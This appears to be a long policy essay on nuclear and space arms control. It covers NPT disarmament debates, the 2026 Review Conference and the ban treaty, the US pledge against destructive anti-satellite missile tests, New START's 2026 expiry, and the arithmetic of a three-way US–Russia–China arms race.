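The combined American and Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986. Leah and Lowther put the cuts since the end of the Cold War at 90 per cent. That is somewhat high for the United States, whose stockpile fell by 83 per cent between the end of 1990 and January 2026. In the same period India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, North Korea built them, and Iran secretly built a plant to enrich uranium. But South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes, three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons on their territory, and the NPT's members made the treaty permanent in 1995. Both sets of events can be used to argue about the effect of the cuts, but they don't show what would have happened without them.

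South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled its secret arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991. Its white government had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but by then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was over. The changes that allowed Gorbachev and Bush to cut their arsenals also removed much of South Africa's reason for having one, so the superpower cuts need not have influenced its decision.

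India and Pakistan are misleading evidence that cuts by nuclear powers fail to restrain other states, because India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan's programme dates from the same decade, long before the superpowers' combined stockpile began to shrink. In Scheinman's account, India wanted to counterbalance China, and Pakistan wanted protection from India. American and Russian cuts did little to reduce either threat. According to Leah and Lowther, North Korea wanted to offset American conventional superiority and paid little or no attention to the shrinking American arsenal.

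Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than Kennedy had feared. Scheinman wrote in 2021 that the number was the same as thirty years earlier. Several causes other than disarmament help to explain this. One is American pressure, which stopped undeclared programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The End of Inhibition*, Bell and colleagues (2023) credit decades of such pressure on allies and adversaries with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they think it is becoming less effective as the balance of power shifts against the United States and American politics becomes more polarised.

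Enforcement also depends on the great powers acting together. The Quincy Institute, a Washington research organisation, warned in January 2026 that Russia and China, which used to support sanctions against proliferators, now obstruct such sanctions. A cut that improves relations among Washington, Moscow and Beijing might therefore do more for non-proliferation than one that only sets an example.

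### Sagan's case for shared responsibility

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, objects to the usual account of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers owe disarmament and everyone else owes non-proliferation. He points out that Articles IV and VI apply to all parties. He also argues that the nuclear powers cannot disarm completely on their own, because no government will want to scrap its last weapons while many other countries have plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Those plants can also make material for bombs.

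Sagan therefore asks non-nuclear states to negotiate international control of such plants, help pay for research on verification, and support stronger action against violators. He thinks American allies should stop asking Washington for nuclear promises that nobody would believe.

He expects the nuclear powers to go first in reducing their reliance on nuclear weapons. He also suggests that they open one or more model civilian plants to advanced IAEA inspection, building on an offer Lyndon Johnson made during the 1967 NPT negotiations. Inspections would do little to stop the nuclear powers making bombs, since they already have enough material, but would show that they accept the rules they want others to follow.

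Non-nuclear states can reasonably reply that they have already given up nuclear weapons. Shaker welcomed the connections Sagan had drawn between different parts of the treaty, but his title, *Shared, But Not Equal Responsibilities*, assigns the burden differently. Sagan is probably right that the last stage of disarmament would need everyone's help. But the United States and Russia are far from that stage, and a government that does not want to cut its arsenal could use other countries' enrichment plants as an excuse to wait.

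### Could cuts push allies towards their own bombs?

Some critics of disarmament fear that American cuts would instead encourage proliferation, by weakening extended deterrence and leading unprotected allies to build their own nuclear weapons. In 2008 the American secretaries of defense and energy, Robert Gates and Samuel Bodman, called the nuclear force "an essential instrument of U.S. nonproliferation policy" for this reason. There is good evidence that protection matters. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of studies on nuclear policy, report that Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found support for the idea that nuclear guarantees reduce allies' incentive to build a bomb.

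The evidence that protection depends on the number of American warheads is much weaker, and Kroenig's null result also counts against this claim. Another test is Europe, where the United States has withdrawn most of the nuclear weapons it kept in 1991. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 100 bombs there now. No ally protected by the United States has since built its own nuclear weapons. However, the Soviet threat was collapsing when most of the American weapons left, so European governments might react differently today.

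Knopf found that allies tended to judge US security guarantees by the quality of their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the opportunities for consultation. South Korea's recent experience fits this pattern. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that the country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew, and polls have found that about 70 per cent of South Koreans favour doing so. In April the United States agreed to create a joint group to discuss nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. The United States did not add warheads to its arsenal, but the agreement did not end South Korea's public debate about building its own.

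Japan could build a bomb more easily than most countries because it has plants for both enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Scheinman thinks its alliance with the United States and its standing in the NPT hold it back, but warns that this could change if Tokyo doubted the American commitment. In Europe, MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi e mette in discussione* (2025) reported that NATO members were debating whether to accept an offer of French nuclear protection or even develop their own weapons.

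The main doubt in all three places is whether the United States would risk a nuclear war for an ally. These doubts grew while the American stockpile stayed roughly constant, so keeping the warheads will not resolve them. A deep cut could still make them worse, especially if Washington announced it without consulting its allies.

Changing what the weapons are for could be just as sensitive. Sagan proposed limiting the American guarantee to retaliation for nuclear attacks, which he thought some allies would welcome. But the Japanese diplomat Yukio Satoh wanted the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation for North Korean chemical and biological attacks as well.

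### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks from 27 April 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate obstacle was Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February for the second time in less than a year. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that American delegates insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

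Disarmament caused a long fight over the draft, though it was not the issue that finally divided the conference. The five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), later drafts dropped or weakened passages on no first use, a successor to New START and pauses in making material for bombs. They also dropped the principle that the treaty's permanence does not entitle the five to keep their weapons permanently. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty but failed because most other states defended it.

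China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, accused one country, clearly meaning the United States, of shifting the "special and primary responsibilities" of the largest nuclear power onto others. Russia actually has the largest arsenal. Sun used the idea of great-power responsibility to argue that China, whose arsenal is growing, should stay out of talks.

Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, followed the last day in New York and thinks the draft had become so weak that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether it passed. This resembles the indirect link Knopf describes, because disappointment with the nuclear powers weakened support for a text that would also have called on violators of inspection agreements to comply. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' reluctance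 to discuss disarmament seriously. The treaty remains in force, and its members will hold their next Review Conference in 2031.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

Many non-nuclear states had already tried another route, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted in 2017 and entered into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. Supporters say it reinforces Article VI of the NPT and closes a legal gap, because the NPT does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) also requires members to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons programmes.

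The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 of the world's 197 states as parties or signatories to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Of these, 75 are full parties, only two more than in early 2025. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Delegates agreed on a UN programme to connect communities harmed by nuclear tests with donors, but postponed a trust fund for victims. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, thinks the conference influenced Britain's decision to open an inquiry into its test veterans and France's decision to widen compensation, although neither step limits weapons.

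The prohibition treaty has passed the threshold of about a third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to cascade, but the nuclear-armed states and the allies that the United States protects have not joined. Scheinman expects the treaty to have no effect on nuclear arsenals for the foreseeable future, but recognises that its supporters want to make the weapons illegitimate over a longer period, as campaigners did with landmines.

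The treaty's growth also bears on the warning that the NPT will unravel if the nuclear powers do not disarm. So far, most of the states unhappy with Article VI have responded by promising again, in stricter terms, not to have nuclear weapons. That is reassuring about those states, but few of them face an enemy that would make them want a bomb.

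## The American pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022 Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in missile tests, and asked every other country to promise the same. The pledge is much narrower than the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came from states that had none, but it was made by a country that had already shot down satellites. Thirty-seven other countries have made the same promise, most of them American allies. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have carried out such tests, have not.

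### Why the debris matters to everyone

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without entering orbit. The collision breaks the satellite into fragments that keep circling the Earth at several kilometres a second, fast enough for a small piece to wreck another spacecraft.

How long the fragments stay in orbit depends mainly on altitude. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own spy satellites at 241 kilometres, where there is enough air to slow debris, and all of it fell out of orbit within 40 days. China had destroyed an old weather satellite at 863 kilometres the year before. That test produced about 3,000 pieces, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022).

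Russia destroyed a defunct satellite at an altitude of about 500 kilometres on 15 November 2021. American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces that day, and Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) puts the eventual total above 1,800. Seven people on the International Space Station, some of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. In some weeks of early 2022, the fragments made tens of thousands of close approaches to working satellites, according to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*.

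Anti-satellite tests by the four countries have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris. Of these, 2,773 (about 40 per cent) were still in orbit when the foundation published its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). In 2013 a piece from the Chinese test hit a Russian satellite. The debris, like fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, harms countries outside the rivalry, so those countries have their own reasons to want the tests stopped.

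### A narrow promise

The United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). A state that makes this pledge can still build and deploy the missiles, and can fire them at an empty point in space, as Russia had been doing before November 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*. The pledge covers tests and does not mention use in war. It also does not cover any other way of attacking a satellite, including jamming, hacking, lasers and co-orbital weapons (spacecraft that manoeuvre close to a satellite to damage it).

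The United States gave up very little with the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington research institute, pointed out that the country had not announced any plan since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile, and that its heavy reliance on satellites gave it an outsized interest in keeping orbits free of debris. The navy used a missile-defence interceptor for the 2008 shot, and the United States still tests similar technology against ballistic missiles. By Kydd's standard the pledge was a weak signal of peaceful intentions, since a government that wanted to dominate space would also want to keep debris away from its own satellites.

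Some Republicans thought the pledge gave away too much. Representative Doug Lamborn of Colorado said it would give China and Russia more chances to threaten American satellites. His colleague Mike Rogers said it "mistakes activity for achievement". Rogers had the better argument. The pledge removed no American weapons, so it is hard to see how it made an attack easier, but it also gave Russia and China no new reason to hold back.

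### Who joined

Canada made the pledge in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. By October 2023, 37 countries had made it, including the United States and all 27 members of the European Union. A year later the total was 38, so the pledge had almost stopped spreading after 18 months.

The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), resolution 77/41, asks all states to make the same pledge. It passed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against, and India and Pakistan were among those that abstained. The Central African Republic had voted for the same text in committee five weeks earlier. About three quarters of the governments that voted in favour have still not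 made the pledge, although most have no such missile and would lose nothing by making it.

Companies have also backed the pledge. Sarah Erickson, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, counts 54 in 17 countries that have endorsed a supporting statement organised by the Secure World Foundation. Many of them own satellites or plan to, and Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban* attributes their concern to the threat debris poses to their profits. Erickson thinks their support makes the pledge more legitimate and could make it easier for more governments to adopt it.

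### Why Russia and China refused

Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space. Their draft, proposed in 2008 and updated in 2014, would ban placing weapons in space and threatening or using force against objects there. Russia also promotes a voluntary pledge never to be the first to place weapons in space. On 1 November 2022 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on both this pledge and the American one.

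| | American pledge | Russian pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2022 | October 2004 |
| Promise | Not to destroy satellites in missile tests | Not to be the first to place weapons in space |
| States that have made it | 38 (November 2024) | 37 (October 2025) |
| Committee vote, November 2022 | 154 for, 8 against, 10 abstaining | 123 for, 50 against, 4 abstaining |
| Main gap | Weapons in orbit | Missiles launched from the ground |

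Russia's delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, explained his country's general objection that afternoon while discussing a related British proposal on responsible behaviour in space. He complained that Western governments were diverting the UN's attention from an arms race to "secondary, less relevant topics" (UN General Assembly First Committee, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2022). He thought they wanted rules that suited them and left them free to fight in space.

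The Russian government's main worry is American missile defence. Vorontsov addressed the committee again three years later and criticised Golden Dome, Donald Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). China made the same complaint in a white paper that November. The American pledge would not restrict Golden Dome.

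Russia's proposals have a similar gap. Its pledge would have allowed the 2021 test, because the missile was on the ground until Russia fired it. Vorontsov also proposed a ban on destroying "other States'" satellites, but China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own. In *Space security governance*, her chapter for the SIPRI yearbook, Raju (2026) recounts American officials' long-standing objections that the draft treaty does not properly define a weapon in space and has no robust means of verification. Russia's record also weakens its case. The Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons into space between 1963 and 1982, and the Secure World Foundation sees evidence that Russia may have tested others since 2017.

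*Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that each side proposes rules only where it would give up little that it values. That seems right, and it is close to Stephen Walt's view of great-power restraint. However, other governments did not feel they had to choose between the two pledges, and at least 84 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both in committee. Indonesia's delegate called voluntary measures like these stepping stones to a treaty.

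### Would a different sponsor have done better?

Tong Zhao uses the Russian and Chinese reaction to this pledge as his main example of why Washington should let other countries take the credit. He would like a partner, preferably in the Global South, to sponsor measures such as a worldwide ban on these tests in Washington's place.

American officials made the pledge easy for Russia and China to oppose. Eric Desautels of the State Department said that they had timed the announcement with the following month's UN meeting on space in mind, and that he hoped it would "reshape the conversation beyond Russia and China's flawed draft treaty", according to C4ISRNET's *US to encourage other nations to join ban on anti-satellite weapons testing* (2022). Officials had already shown the plan to allies, partners and some non-aligned countries. Russian or Chinese diplomats who read Desautels's remarks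 would have had good reason to see the pledge as a move against their own treaty.

Third countries have also had some success on the same subject. On the day it voted on the American text, the committee adopted without a vote an annual resolution from Egypt and Sri Lanka on preventing an arms race in space. Brazil and Egypt later led the merger of two competing UN working groups, one meant to discuss responsible behaviour and the other a binding treaty.

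But a neutral sponsor cannot win a great power's support for a text whose content that power dislikes. In 2025 the United States and Israel voted against the annual arms-race resolution, and the American delegation objected to its mention of the Russian–Chinese draft treaty. Russia and China could likewise reject a Brazilian proposal to ban anti-satellite tests if they wanted to keep the option of testing, or to withhold their agreement as a bargaining chip against Golden Dome.

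If the United States asked other governments to sponsor a ban, it would also give up control of the wording. Sri Lanka abstained on the American resolution because it covered only the testing of one kind of weapon and left out development, production and use. Mexico voted for it but regretted that it contained no express prohibition. Governments like these would probably want a broader ban, which might restrict weapons that the United States intends to keep.

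Zhao is probably right that American sponsorship added to the resistance, but nobody can say by how much until a neutral country proposes the same ban. India may be the country most likely to change its position, since it abstained on the American resolution instead of opposing it. It tested such a missile in 2019, so its pledge would mean more than several from countries that could never have carried out a test.

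Italy tried a different approach in 2025, when it suggested in the First Committee that states consider making the commitment legally binding. As an American ally, Italy is not the kind of sponsor Zhao has in mind, but its idea answers one of Russia's stated objections, that Western governments offer only voluntary rules. Erickson would also like more UN resolutions on the subject. The American pledge has had only one, whereas Russia has brought its own pledge back to the General Assembly almost every year since 2014, and two more countries joined it in 2025.

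### The pledge under Trump

The pledge still stands, but the Trump administration has stopped promoting it. In an October 2025 statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) called for non-binding measures in space and dismissed the Russian resolutions as "unverifiable, hypocritical", without mentioning its own commitment. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour. The Lowy Institute article notes that the pledge was not among them, although it is the sort of voluntary rule the diplomats said they preferred.

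Congress has not made the pledge law, so any president can drop it. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but both lapsed. Congress went further in 1985, when it conditionally banned such tests, though Ronald Reagan threatened the next year to veto a bill that kept the ban.

The Lowy Institute article proposes writing the pledge into law now, as a way to find out at little sacrifice which states really want binding rules. A missile test that destroys something in orbit is easy to define and impossible to hide, which is true of few other space weapons. The United States has not carried out such a test since 2008 and has other ways to disable a satellite, so military planners would have a weak case if they objected that they cannot fully trust a weapon they have never tested against a real target, and that a future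 president might need the option.

The major powers are competing in areas that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had weapons in orbit, the first time it had acknowledged this, but he did not say what they were (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones.

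In late October a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from the ground, according to Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, which cites Reuters. It is not known whether the projectile hit. Asked by reporters about the test, Trump said the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space", CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* reports. The test would not have violated the pledge the United States made in 2022, even if China had made it too, because the weapon was already in orbit and its target was not a satellite.

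### When allies follow and rivals do not

The pledge has not eliminated any weapons, and both of America's main rivals rejected it. Only countries that had never carried out such a test have since joined, so none of the other states whose restraint matters most to the norm has done so yet. Governments have divided in a similar way over American-led declarations on military AI.

Even so, no country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. The pledge may have helped by making another test more damaging diplomatically, but the evidence is thin. Eleven years passed between the American shot of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019 without any pledge, so a five-year gap is not unusual. Russia and China refuse to endorse the limit, but they may be keeping to it out of self-interest, because they have satellites of their own to protect. China reports more than 600 commercial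 space companies, and two of Reuters' sources said its October test left no debris field.

The pledge is most likely to matter if Russia or China is tempted to test again. Desautels argued in 2022 that even a voluntary commitment would help other countries observe a destructive test and attribute it to the state responsible. Russia or China would then face criticism from 38 governments that had accepted the same limit, and from companies whose satellites were at risk from the debris. That criticism would carry less weight if the United States had abandoned the pledge by then.

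## The United States, Russia and China after the last nuclear limits expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not formally reply before the treaty expired. China kept expanding its arsenal, which no treaty has ever capped. In November the three presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to talk about nuclear risks.

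### Russia's pause on intermediate-range missiles

Putin had made a similar offer in February 2019, the day after the United States announced that it was leaving the INF Treaty. He said that Russia would not deploy land-based missiles of the treaty's ranges in any region until the United States had deployed its own there. NATO governments rejected the offer almost immediately. They objected that Russia had already deployed such missiles (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the disputed 9M729, and outside analysts think it may since have formed a fifth.

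Putin improved the offer in October 2020 by proposing inspections to confirm that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, Russian inspectors would check that American missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. In December 2021 Russia proposed an agreement with the United States under which neither country would deploy intermediate-range missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. American officials said they were willing to discuss limits, but they broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

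Russia ended the pause on 4 August 2025. The foreign ministry blamed the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The US Army had taken its Typhon launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and to exercises in Australia in July 2025. Typhon can fire a cruise missile that the INF Treaty would have banned on land. But Russia had new missiles of its own. Three days before the ministry's statement, Putin announced that serial production was under way for the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that Russia had first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Russia deployed it in Belarus in December 2025.

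Dmitry Stefanovich argues in Bidgood and Revill's study that Russia was sincere. He notes that it deployed no such missiles on any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, even while the United States was developing and testing its own. He concedes that critics can attribute this to a lack of industrial capacity. The Oreshnik's timing fits the critics' explanation, because Russia dropped the limit just as its factories were ready to exceed it.

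The terms also favoured Russia, because a freeze in 2019 would have left it with several battalions and the United States with none. This was a good reason to reject the original offer, but a weaker reason to ignore the proposed inspections. If Russia had then obstructed visits to Kaliningrad, NATO would have learned something about its intentions while giving up little.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

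New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. It took effect in 2011, and the two governments extended it once, in 2021, for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits until the treaty ended.

On 22 September 2025 Putin told his Security Council that Russia was ready to respect the New START limits for a further year. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025), the offer depended on the United States acting "in a similar spirit" and avoiding steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. Putin singled out American plans to put missile interceptors in space. Liang notes in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (2025) that he did not ask for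 a signed agreement or even an American announcement.

Putin's spokesman said the next day that Russia had not arranged the offer with Washington beforehand, according to TASS (2025). Vorontsov (2025) repeated the offer at the United Nations a month later. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to talk privately first. Russia's public approach probably did little harm, since the White House press secretary called the offer "pretty good"; the problem was that nobody in Washington followed it up.

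On 5 February American and Russian officials were reportedly in Abu Dhabi discussing a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the talks, but American officials did not. That day Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, criticized New START in a speech described in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). He objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's tactical weapons, whose greater numbers he called an "intolerable disadvantage", or some of Russia's new long-range systems, and that it did not include China.

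Putin's offer would have cost Russia little, because both countries had planned their modernisation programmes around the treaty's limits. It would also have held back the side with more room to grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates how many extra warheads each could load onto the missiles and bombers it already has:

| Extra warheads | United States | Russia |
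|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 (800–900 at most) | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

A Russian government with hostile plans could therefore have made the same offer, so the offer was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Russia had also stopped the inspections and data exchanges that would have let Americans check its compliance. The State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year.

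But the United States could have gained from Putin's offer without trusting his intentions. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the United States if a race began. The Arms Control Association's *Remarks at a Joint Briefing at the UNGA First Committee* argued that a year of mutual restraint would allow time for talks and give the two countries more leverage over China. If Russia would not readmit inspectors, each country could monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence. The United States was not about to exceed the limits and could have withdrawn at any time, so it seems to have had better reason to accept the offer than to leave it unanswered.

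The United States and Russia may have kept to the limits anyway, much as Putin proposed. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia was keeping to the limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. In March Stefanovich thought both countries seemed to be observing them informally. Without data exchanges, this judgement rests on intelligence and outside estimates.

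Kristensen and Korda's January figures imply that each country had deployed almost 1,800 warheads, but this does not show that either breached New START. The figures include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. They also include about 100 American tactical bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not limit. The restraint may not last. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen four missile tubes that the navy had closed on each American ballistic missile submarine to comply with the treaty. The year that Putin offered ends in February 2027.

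### China's small arsenal and why nobody copied it

China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and declared the same day that it would never use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept no more than a few hundred warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. Few countries have restrained themselves for so long, and China did so without a treaty or a matching promise from its main rivals.

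Hardly any states followed China's example. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, but Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. India has a similar policy, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Other nuclear-armed states also have small arsenals, but they had their own reasons, including cost, so their choices are poor evidence of Chinese influence.

China's example was easy to ignore partly because a government that intended to strike first could also pledge not to, and nobody could prove a breach until it was too late. Storing warheads apart from missiles was more convincing, but China could not let other governments see this because a small force survives an attack by staying hidden. Foreign governments could also suspect that China had few weapons only because it was poor.

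China's rivals had little reason to copy its restraint. American and Soviet planners sized their forces against each other, and a few hundred Chinese warheads did not change what either thought it needed. The United States also relied on the threat of first use to protect allies from conventional attack. Tong Zhao writes in Bidgood and Revill's study that China would have to answer, among other questions, whether an American no-first-use pledge would encourage Chinese aggression against those allies.

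China still promotes the idea. Its 2025 white paper on arms control proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt no first use. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that critics consider this unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. Zhao would rather Washington ask questions about the proposal than dismiss it. For example, Washington could ask whether China would count a demonstration shot, fired in a crisis to frighten an enemy without killing anyone, as first use. China's answers would show how seriously its officials have thought about the pledge.

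China's small arsenal is now growing quickly. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026) cites an estimate of 410 Chinese warheads in 2023, and Kristensen and Korda put the number at 620 in January 2026, an increase of about 70 a year. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Associated Press report *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (WDBO, 2026), which also quotes Trump as saying that China would "catch us within 10 years".

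To match the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States now deploys, China would have to add about 115 a year for a decade, somewhat faster than it has been building. To match the full American stockpile of 3,700 in the same time, it would have to add more than 300 a year.

China's build-up began after American and Russian stockpiles had fallen by more than four fifths from their peaks, so those cuts did not persuade China to keep its arsenal small. Chinese officials say they are worried about other things, above all American missile defences. Missile defences threaten a small arsenal more than a large one, and the United States can cut its large arsenal a great deal without making China's any safer.

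### Why matching two rivals never ends

The growth of China's arsenal has led some American strategists to argue that the United States must deter two large nuclear powers at once. Suppose Russia and the United States each deploy 1,550 warheads and China has 600. If American planners decide to match Russia and China combined, they need 2,150. If Russia then builds up to 2,150 to equal the United States, the Russian and Chinese total rises to 2,750, and the United States has to build more warheads again to match it.

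| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,550 | 1,550 | 600 |
| After round 1 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 600 |
| After round 2 | 2,750 | 2,750 | 600 |
| After round 3 | 3,350 | 3,350 | 600 |

Each round adds 600 warheads to each arsenal, so the United States and Russia each have 1,550 + 600*n* after *n* rounds. The United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants as many as the United States, so more building cannot satisfy both governments unless China has no warheads.

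The race is worse if China responds by trying to keep its warhead count at the starting ratio of about 39 per cent of the American number. The United States then needs roughly 4,140 warheads by the third round, more than its present stockpile.

China could not end this race by stopping alone. If it stayed at 600 warheads, the United States and Russia would still each add 600 in every round. The United States could end the race by no longer trying to match both rivals combined, and Russia could end it by not matching the first American increase.

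Real planners do more than add up their enemies' warheads, but some of their reasoning has a similar effect. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), wants a "modest" increase in American warheads because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, replied that Russia and China would then increase their numbers too, leaving the United States with "the same problem".

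Long's argument depends on the United States targeting Chinese weapons. If it planned only to retaliate, the number of warheads it needs would rise more slowly as China's arsenal grew. If it wanted 500 warheads to survive any attack and expected half of its force to survive, it would need 1,000 whether China had 600 or 1,200, unless the extra Chinese warheads could destroy more of the American force. They would be little use against submarines at sea. But an American president might want the option of destroying enemy missiles before they are launched, which would require more warheads with every silo China fills.

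### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

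The promise had no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The sentence about nuclear war dates from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's meeting in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and also said they wanted to work towards a world without nuclear weapons.

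That morning, Trump told Fox News he would love China to stop building. According to Arms Control Today, he then said that "they" agree to stop but ask whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. He added that a country needs only about ten, but that such a cut would be hard for him to make.

Trump did not say who had asked this, or when, and China has published no such proposal. He may have been adding a number to China's usual position, that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Xi did not repeat that condition in the remarks China released before the meeting. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, or Xi may only have been tactful as the host.

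A cut of 2,000 warheads would reduce American forces less than it sounds. The United States would still have about 1,700, almost three times China's current number. Since it keeps about 1,930 in storage, it would have to give up only about 70 that it now deploys. Russia would be a bigger difficulty, because if it did not join in, its stockpile of 4,400 would be more than two and a half times the American one.

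### What stands in the way

The three arsenals differ so much in size that any common limit is hard to design. If all three countries froze their stockpiles at today's levels, China would accept about one warhead for every six American and seven Russian ones. Japan's admirals resented a ratio of three to five in 1922, even with the freeze on bases in return. An equal ceiling would avoid that grievance, but a ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal. A Kremlin spokesman told TASS in September 2025 that talks should begin between Washington and Moscow but would eventually have to deal with the British and French arsenals too. Britain and France have both announced increases, and neither wants to join such talks.

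China would probably want limits on missile defence in exchange for accepting a lower number. In May 2025, China and Russia jointly condemned Trump's Golden Dome missile shield. They complained that the plan rejects the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which they think stability depends on, and that it would also support strikes on missiles before launch (ECNS, *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality*, 2025).

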